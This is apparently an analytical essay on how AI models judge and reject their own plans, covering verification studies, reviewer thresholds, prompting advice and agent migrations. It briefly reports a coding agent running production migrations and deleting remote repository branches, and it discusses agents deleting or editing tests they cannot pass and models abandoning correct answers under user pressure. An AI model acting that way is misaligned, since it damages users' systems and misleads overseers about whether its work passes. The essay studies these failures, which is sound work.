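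A more capable model won't necessarily produce fewer flawed plans, because developers can give it harder work. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, recommends that model for tasks that take a person hours, days or weeks, and suggests that developers start with harder tasks than they would have given earlier models. Rejecting a plan late in such a long task can also waste days of work, which raises R along with A. The case for strictness is therefore strongest before the work begins.

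### Strong models make less visible mistakes

Zhou and colleagues measured how easy different models' mistakes are to detect. They had 15 models, ranging from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to GPT-4o, solve problems in math, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and then judge one another's complete answers. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. To compare the models' mistakes fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once.

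One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong math answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the other checkers showed the same pattern in all three subjects. Most checkers accepted more than 70% of correct answers whichever model wrote them, and accepted somewhat more of those written by strong models.

Weak models often contradict themselves, get basic arithmetic wrong or never state a final answer, and a checker can spot these errors without understanding the problem well. GPT-4.1-mini found fewer of them in wrong answers from stronger models. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so its solution is internally consistent.

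The drop from 68% to 17% probably overstates the effect. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and checkers tend to be lenient toward related models. Mistakes in the answer keys would also exaggerate the drop. If a key is wrong, every model will seem to get the problem wrong, so the problem stays in the comparison, and a strong model's correct answer counts as an error the checker missed. Still, neither seems large enough to explain a pattern across 15 checkers.

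### Why checkers reject correct answers to hard problems

As problems got harder, checkers rejected more of the correct answers, while their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they are judging. On hard problems their own solution is often wrong, so they reject correct answers that disagree with it. Mistakes of this kind appeared in 39% of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems, which leaves most of them unexplained.

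When a model checks an answer only by solving the problem again, a disagreement between the two answers is strong evidence of a flaw if the task is easy for the model, but almost no evidence if the task is at the limit of its ability. Suppose the model rejects an answer whenever the second attempt differs. If it solves the problem 95% of the time, it will reject 5% of correct answers. If it solves the problem 30% of the time, it will reject 70% of them. Assuming wrong answers almost never match each other, a disagreement is about 20 times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one on the easy problem, but only 1.4 times as likely on the hard one.

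This kind of check can be worse than guessing when there are few possible answers. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a three-option question that the checker always gets wrong. The checker rejects every correct answer, and it accepts half of the wrong ones because it has picked one of the two wrong options.

A more capable checker helps most on problems of medium difficulty, where the accuracy of verdicts rose almost linearly with the checker's ability to solve problems. On hard math problems, accuracy leveled off. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one hard group and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet their verdicts were almost equally accurate. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models missed errors in proofs more often than frontier models, by an average of 13.3 percentage points, while their false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.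 So as a model improves, it gets better at checking, but its mistakes also become harder to detect.

### How much a check adds

Verifier gain combines these effects in one number. Let a be the share of answers that are correct before any check, f the false rejection rate and m the false acceptance rate. The check accepts a(1 − f) correct answers and (1 − a)m wrong ones, so the accuracy of the accepted answers is

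a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m].

Subtracting a and simplifying gives

gain = a(1 − a)(1 − f − m) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m].

The gain is zero when the check accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate (f + m = 1). The gain cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that were wrong before the check.

If a model has an accuracy of 50%, and its check rejects 10% of correct answers (f = 0.1) and accepts 30% of wrong ones (m = 0.3), then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 25 percentage points. If a stronger model has an accuracy of 90%, but its mistakes are so hard to see that the same check accepts 80% of them (m = 0.8), then 0.81/(0.81 + 0.08) = 91% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of only 1 point. The table shows the effects of higher accuracy and harder-to-see mistakes separately, with f = 0.1 throughout.

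| Accuracy before the check | Gain if m = 0.3 | Gain if m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Either change alone removes most of the gain. One in eight of the weaker model's rejections discards a correct answer, compared with more than four in five of the stronger model's.

Zhou and colleagues found the same thing when they used GPT-4o to filter other models' answers. Filtering added little for the strongest generators and helped most with fairly weak ones, which produced enough correct answers to select from and made mistakes that GPT-4o could detect. On math problems that models typically solved 70% to 80% of the time, filtering cut Gemma 2 27B's lead over Gemma 2 9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

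### Why pooled figures can mislead

A verifier gain measured over many problems can be large even if the verifier is useless on each of them. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. Suppose also that the verifier accepts 90% of answers to easy problems and 10% of answers to hard ones, whether or not they are correct. Overall accuracy is 50%, but 82% of the accepted answers are correct because most of them are answers to easy problems, so the pooled gain is 32 points.

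A model that has to answer every problem would gain nothing from this check. If it kept drafting until the check accepted a draft, it would still be right 90% of the time on easy problems and 10% on hard ones. The check recognizes easy problems, which helps in deciding which answers to withhold or pass to a person, but not in choosing between a plan and its replacement on the same task.

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain using figures pooled across problems. They tested it on 144 pairs of solvers and checkers, using real resampling with up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher predicted gain improved more, which supports using the measure to rank pairs, though the predicted gains could still be too high for every pair. Zhou and colleagues avoid this risk by computing the gain on each problem separately and then averaging.

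### Strong models gain little from checking their own answers

Zhou and colleagues varied the solver and the checker separately, but in a self-check one model does both jobs. Lu and colleagues compared self-checks with checks by other models, using 37 models on nine benchmarks that ranged from Sudoku to social science questions. Each check judged a complete answer. The self-check results come from the 21 models that had post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

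Models gained the least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checks by a related model, and the most from checks by a model from another family. Models that solved more problems didn't gain more from checking themselves. They rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones. When the checker came from another family, it accepted wrong answers more often if the two models' solutions were more similar, which fits the own-error effect in medical images.

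Lu and colleagues tested whether reasoning models gain little from a second check because they already check their work while solving a problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait," and found at least one in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If a model has already caught the mistakes it can detect, a second check will probably miss most of those that remain.

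This is plausible, but I doubt it is the whole explanation. Post-training also reduced the self-check gain for Qwen2.5, which almost never checks its work unprompted. Higher accuracy and a greater tendency to accept its own errors would be enough to cause that reduction. The search also counts words, which are evidence that a model paused but not that it found anything.

Those pauses achieve less than their number suggests. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after reaching a first candidate answer. More than 90% of their later reflections left that answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Unprompted checking after the first answer therefore probably removes few of the errors that a second pass would look for. Earlier checks may remove more, but the study did not count them.

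### An apparently contrary result

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that self-improvement grew with the computing power used to pre-train a model. They sampled 128 answers to each problem from a model, had it score each answer once, and measured how much more accurate the highest-scoring answers were than the full set. With the better scoring methods, larger models from the same family improved more on two sets of math problems.

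The *relative* gain, meaning the improvement as a share of the errors available to fix, is the measure that grew. The absolute gain, which Lu and colleagues report, showed no such trend. The Qwen2 family's results on grade-school math show why. The table gives the gain in percentage points when models wrote out their reasoning and scored each answer from 1 to 10.

| Model that wrote the answers | Gain from checking itself | Gain with the 72B model as checker |
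|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 2.8 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The largest model was by far the best checker of weak models' answers, but its advantage disappeared when it checked its own. It was better at finding errors, but its own errors were fewer and subtler, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

The relative gain can also rise without any improvement in checking. In the earlier example with f = 0.1 and m = 0.3, raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the gain from 25 points to 6, but raises the share of the possible improvement from 50% to 64%. A fixed check does better on this measure because more of the answers it accepts are correct. This doesn't fully explain the result of Song, Zhang and colleagues, since the errors were also getting subtler and a fixed check would have struggled to catch them. But it does mean that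 the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

Another explanation, from Lu and colleagues, is that the earlier study used older model families. In their own results, older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also gained more from self-checks than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did. Song, Zhang and colleagues also tested only base models, without post-training, and limited answers to 512 tokens. That leaves a model little room to check its work as it goes, so a separate check has more mistakes to find.

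In both studies, the effect of self-checking depends on the kind of task. On trivia questions, it changed the accuracy of Qwen2 models by less than one point at every size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, three sizes of Qwen2 gained nothing, but the 72-billion-parameter model improved from 9% correct to 26%. A model has to be able to follow the rules of Sudoku before it can check a solution. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that small models often made correct solutions wrong when revising them, while models with 12 billion parameters or more made better use of feedback. The gain from self-checking can therefore rise with capability at first, then fall once few visible errors remain.

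### What happened with models from 2026

Most of these models are now two or more generations old. Luo and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as agents on 89 command-line tasks. They judged the first complete solution in each run. The agents checked that solution in 99.5% of runs, although they weren't instructed to. The verifier gains in the table are calculated from their figures.

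| Agent | First solutions correct | Wrong solutions caught | Verifier gain | Caught errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 18 points | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 15 points | 68% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 18 points | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 18 points | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 15 points | 75% |

The four strongest agents caught a smaller share of their own wrong solutions than the weakest, Qwen3.5-9B, did. False rejection rates were similar, between 7% and 10%, so the stronger agents were mostly worse at telling wrong solutions from right ones, with a d′ between 1.3 and 1.6 compared with about 2.0 for Qwen3.5-9B. Either subtler mistakes or harder tasks could explain this. The strongest agents fail mainly on tasks that every agent fails, while Qwen3.5-9B also fails on easy ones, where errors may be more obvious.

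GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were also wrong more often than Qwen3.5-9B when they rejected a solution. When Qwen3.5-9B reported an error, the solution was wrong 99% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.5 and 85% for Opus 4.8. This is partly because a much larger share of GPT-5.5's and Opus 4.8's solutions were correct.

Yet the verifier gain was still 15 to 18 points for the four strongest agents, compared with 20 to 25 for the five mid-strength agents that the table leaves out. Half of the strongest agents' first solutions were still wrong, which left many errors to catch, and the agents could run their code. These two differences probably explain why the agents gained so much more than the reasoning models in Lu and colleagues' study, although some of the gain may come from pooling easy and hard tasks.

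Weak and strong agents differed most in what happened after they rejected a solution. Qwen3.5-9B caught and repaired about 16% of its wrong solutions. The four strongest agents caught and repaired 33% to 41% of theirs, even though they caught fewer overall. Their replacements were better, and here that outweighed the loss of discrimination. GPT-5.5 went from 49% correct at its first solution to 79% at the end of its runs. Errors caught in the first round of checks account for only about 19 of those 30 points, so later rounds must have fixed others.

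*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports the opposite for three older models. The strongest, a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time, corrected only 16.7% of its errors, compared with 27% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for a Claude model. The DeepSeek rate is less certain than the others because it is based on fewer errors. More importantly, these models had no outside feedback. A strong model may be nearly unable to fix its remaining errors by rereading, but able to fix them quite easily once a program crashes and prints the reason.

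None of this shows whether the newest models set their thresholds well. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "over-verification" among the differences between Claude Opus 5 and earlier Opus models, but gives no rates. At least one recent model may therefore check more than its tasks require.

### What this means for a second check

A second pass by a strong model over its own finished answer will usually add little, but it can still be worthwhile. In the example with 90% accuracy, f = 0.1 and m = 0.8, checking 1,000 answers catches 20 wrong ones and discards 90 right ones. Obeying the check is therefore worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a change to a bank's software, but it is unlikely for a chat reply that the user can question.

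The second check is more useful if it adds something new, for example by running the code or using a model with different weaknesses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 and compared pairs of reviews. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The records of the Opus reviews are also incomplete, and planted errors aren't the model's own, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

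A second model may also help less as models improve. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which the more accurate models' errors were more alike. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

A cheaper option is to have the same model check the plan in a fresh session. In its developer guide, Anthropic says that separate checkers with a fresh context tend to outperform self-critique by Claude Fable 5, but it gives no measurements. The model still won't catch its own misconceptions in a fresh session.

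A model's general capability also doesn't determine how well it checks itself. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a checker without human grading and used it to guide revisions by Qwen3-8B, which then outperformed Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, on hard reasoning problems. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples in which a stronger model took over its first solutions, checked them and repaired them. Its score on the command-line tasks rose from 46% to 63%. Training it on the stronger model's complete runs raised the score to only 55%, perhaps because a model learns more about checking from the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

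All of these studies judged finished answers or solutions. With an intermediate plan, there is often nothing to run yet, so checking it may be closer to rereading an answer than to testing code, with a correspondingly small gain. But a plan takes much less work to replace before anyone has carried it out, so a strong model could reasonably discard one on a suspicion that would not justify discarding the finished work.

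## How instructions change what a model rejects

A developer's instructions also affect whether a model discards a plan because of a possible flaw. The same model can detect the same flaws under two different prompts but act on far more of them under one than the other. The best-documented case is code review, where a model reads a proposed change to a program and comments on the problems it finds. Code review covers finished changes rather than plans, but a model reviewing its own plan could go wrong in the same way.

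### A better reviewer that reports fewer bugs

Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* warns about review prompts tuned for older models. These prompts often include phrases such as "be conservative," "don't nitpick" or "only report high-severity issues." Sonnet 5 follows such phrases more faithfully than older models did. It may investigate the code just as thoroughly and find a bug, but leave it out of the review because it judges the bug to be below the stated bar.

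*Precision* is the share of reported problems that are real, and *recall* is the share of real bugs that the reviewer reports. Anthropic expects precision to rise with Sonnet 5, but recall can fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs. Here is how that could happen, with invented numbers, when two models review code containing 100 bugs and the prompt asks only for severe ones:

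| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs found | 60 | 80 |
| Real bugs reported | 45 | 35 |
| False alarms reported | 15 | 4 |
| Precision | 75% | 90% |
| Recall | 45% | 35% |

The newer model finds 20 more bugs but reports 10 fewer, so a developer who looked only at recall would conclude that it was the worse reviewer. Anthropic's explanation is that the model is just following the prompt. It gives no measurements to support this, and the explanation is convenient for a company whose new model scores lower. But the developer can easily test it by running both models again with an instruction to report everything. If the explanation is right, the newer model should then have the higher recall.

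The phrases in these prompts also affect the model differently. "Only report high-severity issues" changes which flaws count, so a model can leave out a bug even when it is certain of it. "Be conservative" changes the threshold, but the direction is unclear. A reviewer could be conservative about making comments, which makes it more lenient toward the code, or about letting doubtful code through, which makes it stricter. If developers want the model to filter its own findings, Anthropic recommends describing the bar concretely. In its example, the model is told to report any bug that could cause incorrect behavior, a test failure or a misleading result, and to leave out only matters such as style and naming.

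Sonnet 5 interprets instructions most literally at low effort settings, where it reasons less. It also doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another on its own. A developer who tells it to question the assumptions behind the first stage of a plan probably shouldn't expect it to question those behind the second.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* has a shorter version of the same warning. The guide for Claude Fable 5 doesn't have one, and it reports that Fable 5 finds noticeably more bugs than Claude Opus 4.8. But it also says a brief instruction can steer most of Fable 5's behavior, so a careless "don't nitpick" might well suppress its findings too.

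### Instructions to check, and to stop checking

Old instructions can also make a model check too much. Opus 5 verifies its work without being told to, and Anthropic advises developers to delete lines such as "include a final verification step for any non-trivial task." In its experience, deleting them saves tokens with no loss of quality. Anthropic also suggests telling Opus 5 not to double-check its work with subagents, which are separate model sessions it can start for parts of a task.

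The advice for Fable 5 is nearly the opposite. On long tasks, Anthropic recommends explicitly telling the model to set up a checking method and use it at regular intervals, with subagents comparing the work against the specification. Task length may explain much of the difference. An early mistake in a run that lasts days can ruin everything built on it, while rechecking a short task mostly repeats what the model has already done.

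Anthropic recommends asking Claude models to check their work against stated criteria before finishing, except for Opus 5. It also lists "verification on coding tasks" among the ways Claude Sonnet 5.5 differs from Sonnet 5, so checking habits can change between releases. Anthropic tells developers to treat advice that names a model as measured on that model, and to test it before applying it to another. OpenAI similarly advises developers using GPT-6.2 Astra to reconsider old instructions to be concise, because the model tends to write more concisely by default.

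Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes deliberates for too long. For those cases, Anthropic offers a sample prompt telling it to choose an approach, commit to it, and reconsider only if new information "directly contradicts" its reasoning. This instruction makes the model less likely to reject its current plan. That should help a model that keeps abandoning sound approaches, but it could hurt one that sticks with a wrong diagnosis, as many of the command-line agents in *Failure as a Process* did.

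A model that reads instructions literally could also apply "directly contradicts" too strictly. Three failed fixes don't strictly contradict a diagnosis, since each fix may itself have been bad, but together they are good reason to doubt it. Anthropic's prompt adds that the model can change course later if the approach fails, which gives the model some room to respond to evidence that builds up slowly.

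### Why OpenAI preferred fewer false alarms

Anthropic's advice leaves the developer to decide how many doubtful findings to accept. OpenAI had to make this decision for its own code reviewer, which it trained as part of the coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team deliberately gave up some recall to get fewer false alarms. The main reason was that people bypass a slow or noisy tool, and it can't protect them if they ignore it.

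They also state the trade-off as a formula. Let q be the probability that a finding is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of having a person verify it, and F the damage from a false alarm. A finding is worth reporting if

qS − V − (1 − q)F > 0,

which rearranges to

q > (V + F)/(S + F).

This is the earlier cost rule with the reader's time added. Suppose verifying a finding takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage. A bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting if the reviewer is at least 21% sure of it (15/70). For a bug that would waste 12 minutes, the threshold is 68%. A typo that would waste 3 minutes is never worth reporting, even if the reviewer is certain, because checking the comment takes longer than the time it would save. Trębacz and colleagues similarly note that correct comments on style can do more harm than good.

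The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent in the cloud. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. In OpenAI's own engineering work, the figure is 52.7%. These figures are a rough guide to precision, because an author can ignore a correct comment or make a change the code didn't need. They also don't count the bugs the reviewer missed, which a policy of few false alarms makes more common.

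The Codex reviewer and the Codex code writer are the same model. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar response rates to its comments on Codex-written and human-written code as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on both. But the response rates might be similar even if the reviewer missed more of the mistakes in Codex's code. In a separate test on bugs that people had already confirmed, it consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's. Its recall on Codex's code also fell faster when it had fewer reasoning tokens. Both results would be expected if a model is worse at finding its own errors, though Codex's bugs may simply be harder to find.

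Plain-language instructions moved the reviewer along the trade-off between catching problems and avoiding false alarms. The strictest instruction in effect asked for only the most critical and certain problems, and the loosest asked for as many findings as possible. With access to the whole code repository and the ability to run code, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. In terms of signal detection theory, the instructions changed the threshold and the extra access improved discrimination.

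OpenAI showed in 2024 that such a trade-off can be adjusted, using CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of code. Its search procedure produced several critiques and chose one using a quality score plus a bonus for each problem the critique pointed out. A larger bonus led to more complete critiques but also more invented problems. Trębacz and colleagues say that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment.

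When OpenAI trains models to write code, however, its automated checks aim to catch as many mistakes as possible, and some false alarms are acceptable. No person has to read each finding, so V is close to zero. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both jobs, partly because a model trained to satisfy an oversensitive checker may learn to write overcautious code.

When a model checks its own intermediate plan, no person reads its doubts, so raising one does little harm. But acting on a mistaken doubt may mean replacing a sound plan. It therefore makes sense for the model to raise doubts freely but be more careful about acting on them.

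### Listing the doubts before judging them

This is the remedy that Anthropic recommends for code review. In the first stage, the model reports everything it finds, including minor and uncertain problems, with a confidence level and an estimated severity for each. A second stage then decides what to keep. Suppose an agent plans to rename a field in a company's customer database overnight, and lists four doubts before it starts. The numbers are invented:

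| Doubt | Chance it is real | Hours lost if real | Hours to deal with it now | Expected loss (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup may lack the newest records | 15% | 40 | 1 | 6.0 |
| A weekly report may still use the old name | 60% | 3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| The job may run past opening time | 30% | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| The script names its variables inconsistently | 95% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The agent should deal with a doubt if the expected loss is greater than the time needed to fix it. It should therefore check the backup and fix the report, and leave the other two alone. If the developer had instead told the agent to raise only problems that were both serious and certain, a model that took this literally would have raised none of the four. The missing records are serious but unlikely, the variable names are certain but trivial, and the other two are neither serious enough nor certain enough.

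Keeping the list also lets the agent change the threshold without repeating the review. If the developer points out that running past opening time would lose 20 hours rather than 5, the expected loss from the third doubt rises to 6 hours, and the doubt becomes worth dealing with. After a single-pass review, the agent would have to look for the problem again.

An agent that drops each doubt as it comes up can't judge their combined risk, which is another reason to keep the list when judging a whole plan. Suppose an agent should reject any plan with more than a 20% chance of a flaw, and it has five independent doubts, each with a 10% chance of ruining the plan. If it applies the limit to each doubt separately, it discards all five and continues. But the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so it should have rejected the plan or resolved some of the doubts first. Doubts about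 the same plan are rarely fully independent, which would usually make the combined chance smaller.

In its guide to Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. A long list of gaps is therefore not in itself a reason to reject a plan, and acting on all of them leads to needless layers of code and tests for cases that can't happen. Anthropic suggests telling the reviewer to flag only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements, which moves some of the filtering back into the first stage.

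Separating the stages also doesn't, by itself, help the model tell real problems from imaginary ones. The second stage depends on the confidence figures from the first, and in Theron's experiment the small models' figures hardly differed between flawed and sound steps. A filter based on such figures would discard real problems about as readily as imaginary ones. Running a test or opening the relevant file in the second stage gives the model new evidence. In the database example, the agent could settle the most serious doubt by looking at the backup.

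### When someone asks "are you sure?"

A user can also change a model's threshold without meaning to. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is requesting another check, but a model may treat the question as a sign that its answer was wrong. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues (2023) used such messages to challenge language models' answers to classification questions. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and every model became less accurate. Those models are several generations old. Anthropic reports that sycophancy, or telling people what they seem to want to hear, is markedly lower in Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but sycophancy covers much more than abandoning answers when questioned.

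The question "are you sure?" is evidence of an error only to the extent that people ask it more often about wrong answers than right ones. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a user asks the question after 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of an error rises to 25% when the user asks. The model then has good reason to check again, though its answer is still probably right. If an automated system asks the question after every answer, the chance stays at 10%, and the model should change its estimate only because of what it finds when it checks.

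In their self-correction experiments, Huang and colleagues automatically followed every complete answer, right or wrong, with the same prompt to review it and find problems. The prompt therefore gave no information about whether a particular answer was wrong, but its wording implied that problems existed. This wording may have contributed to GPT-3.5's steep fall in accuracy on commonsense questions, although the model was also poor at judging its own answers.

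Sometimes a user gives evidence of an error, such as a failed test or a line of a proof that doesn't follow. A model should weigh this like any other evidence and consider that the user or the test may be mistaken. Similarly, Anthropic suggests that before Fable 5 runs a command that changes a system, it should check that the evidence supports that specific action, because a sign that resembles a known failure may have another cause.

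An answer that is probably wrong may still be better than a particular replacement. On a question with four options, a model might give its first answer a 40% chance of being right and each of the others 20%. The first answer is probably wrong, but switching to any other would halve the chance of success. A model under pressure to change something can easily make this mistake, with plans as well as answers. The right response to such a doubt is to look for more information, or to keep the plan and state the uncertainty.

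### When a model should depart from its instructions

One reason for a model to obey a strictness instruction is that the developer knows things the model doesn't. A reviewer told to report only severe problems can't tell how much time its readers have, or whether another tool already handles the minor ones. Obedience also makes the model's behavior easier to adjust. If a reviewer ignores its instruction whenever it thinks a finding is important enough, the developer can't predict what changing the wording will do. For this reason, Anthropic presents Sonnet 5's tendency to follow instructions literally as an advantage in carefully tuned systems.

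High stakes can strengthen the case for a strict instruction. For agents that handle payments, Anthropic recommends instructing Claude not to send money, even when a person says they have checked and approved the transfer. This will sometimes stop a legitimate payment, but the agent can't reliably verify such a claim, and a delay usually does less harm than a fraudulent transfer. Anthropic also advises having a person approve every call to a tool that can move money, because the instruction alone doesn't block a transfer.

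The argument for letting a model use judgment is that developers write instructions for situations they expect. In its advice on long coding tasks, Anthropic suggests reminding Claude that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests," because doing so could lead to missing or buggy functionality. That rule is sensible when an agent might delete a test it can't pass. In the Django run, however, the failing test checked for behavior that the agent had to remove to resolve the issue. Taken literally, the rule would have excluded the correct plan and favored a redesign that kept the old behavior.

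An agent that knows the rule exists to protect functionality can see that updating an outdated test doesn't threaten that functionality. Anthropic recommends giving reasons for instructions in general, since Claude can generalize from the explanation. But an agent that has misread the task could use the same reason to persuade itself just as easily that a good test is outdated.

As a compromise, Anthropic recommends that Opus 5 say in a sentence when a request seems mistaken or it sees a better approach, then continue with the task as asked. The developer can read the objection quickly, and the model doesn't silently replace the developer's judgment with its own. In another sample prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to report incorrect tests instead of working around them. With that instruction, the Django agent could have kept its patch, left the old test alone and explained why the test failed.

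Stating an objection and then proceeding works less well when the next action is hard to undo, which is why published rules for agents call for stopping to ask in such cases. It also fails if nobody reads the objection. For a model reviewing code under the instruction "don't nitpick", even a sentence about a minor bug is what the instruction was meant to prevent. The model could obey and still add one line saying, for example, that it withheld six minor findings, so that the developer knows to ask for them.

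## Rejecting a plan while acting as an agent

A model working on a math problem can discard a step and try again from the same point, because nothing outside its transcript has changed. An agent often can't do this, because it may have already deleted a file, emailed a customer or issued a refund, and dropping the plan doesn't undo those actions. Stopping halfway can also leave things worse than finishing the plan or never starting it. While the agent deliberates, other people and programs keep changing the records it is working on.

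### One migration, five choices

Suppose an agent is converting a million customer records to a new format overnight, in batches. The website's current program reads only the old format, and a new program that goes live in the morning reads only the new one. The agent made a backup before starting and will delete it as the last step. After converting 600,000 records, it notices that its script drops the country code from foreign phone numbers. The script may be damaging other data too.

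The agent can continue and repair the numbers later, revise the script and carry on, roll back by restoring the backup, ask the engineer on call, or stop. The table gives invented losses in hours of work:

| Choice | Only phone numbers damaged | Other data damaged too | Average, with a 20% chance of wider damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, repair later | 3 | 60 | 14.4 |
| Revise the script | 2 | 40 | 9.6 |
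| Roll back | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Ask, with an answer in an hour | 3 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Stop where it is | 30 | 30 | 30.0 |

Stopping partway through the migration is the worst choice here, because the current program can't read 600,000 of the records and the new one can't read the other 400,000. Every customer could log in before the migration began and could do so again if it finished.

The figures for asking assume that the engineer can tell how far the damage goes and that the agent then revises or rolls back accordingly. If nobody answers until morning and the delay is ten hours instead of one, the average loss from asking rises to 13.2 hours, and the agent should roll back instead. If the agent is nearly sure of its diagnosis, with the chance of wider damage below about 3%, revising the script at once is better than asking.

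The agent may be able to settle the question on its own by comparing a sample of converted records with the backup. If that takes 15 minutes and gives a clear answer, the average loss is about 3.5 hours, which is less than for any choice in the table. The check carries almost no risk because it only reads the records.

These losses change as the work proceeds. Before the first batch, rejecting the plan would have wasted only the effort of planning. After 600,000 records, rolling back takes eight hours and erases any changes customers have made since the backup, so the loss grows the longer the agent waits. Once the agent deletes the backup, it can't roll back. If keeping the backup for another day loses 0.1 hours and deleting it wrongly loses 200, then to minimize expected loss the agent should keep it whenever the chance of an undiscovered fault is above 0.05%. But a 15% chance of wider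 damage would still be low enough to favor revising the script over rolling back, so the agent needs a different level of strictness for each decision.

Agents make mistakes of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents with its coding agent, including one where the agent tried to run migrations on a production database and another where it misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Anthropic blames overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative the user hadn't intended.

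### Why a plan should resist reconsideration

One new fact can change the best choice, but the philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) against reconsidering a plan after every step. People have limited time to think, and a plan saves some of that time only if it settles certain questions in advance. A plan also lets other people plan around it. In the migration, the web team has scheduled its new program for the morning because it expects the agent to be finished by then. An agent that reconsidered its whole plan after every batch would lose both benefits, even if it reasoned well each time.

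In 1988, Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed a design for an agent that normally ignores options that conflict with its current plan. An override makes the agent reconsider the plan if an option seems important enough. A tip about a slightly faster script would not trigger the override, but missing country codes should. In this design, an agent needs one threshold for reopening a plan and another for rejecting it, and the first can be low without the second being low.

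In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. Their simulated agents earned points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared on a grid. A *bold* agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, and a *cautious* agent reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the holes came and went relative to the agent's speed, and scored each agent by the share of the available points it collected.

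When the world changed slowly, the bold agent did better, because the cautious one spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. As the world changed faster, every agent's score fell, but the cautious agent tended to outscore the bold one because it could abandon hopeless plans and take new opportunities. Reconsidering was also less worthwhile when planning took longer. A committed agent did better if it watched for specific events, such as its target hole disappearing, which is close to what Bratman and his coauthors had proposed.

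In the migration, the agent's script is unlikely to change by itself between batches, so rereading the whole plan each time would achieve little. The agent should watch the customers' records and the time left before morning, since both change.

### Agents that don't look

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* that language-model agents can behave like the bold agents. They tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 tasks such as routing deliveries and assigning patients to hospital beds. A hidden program checked every action and ended the run at the first impossible one, such as moving a patient into an occupied bed.

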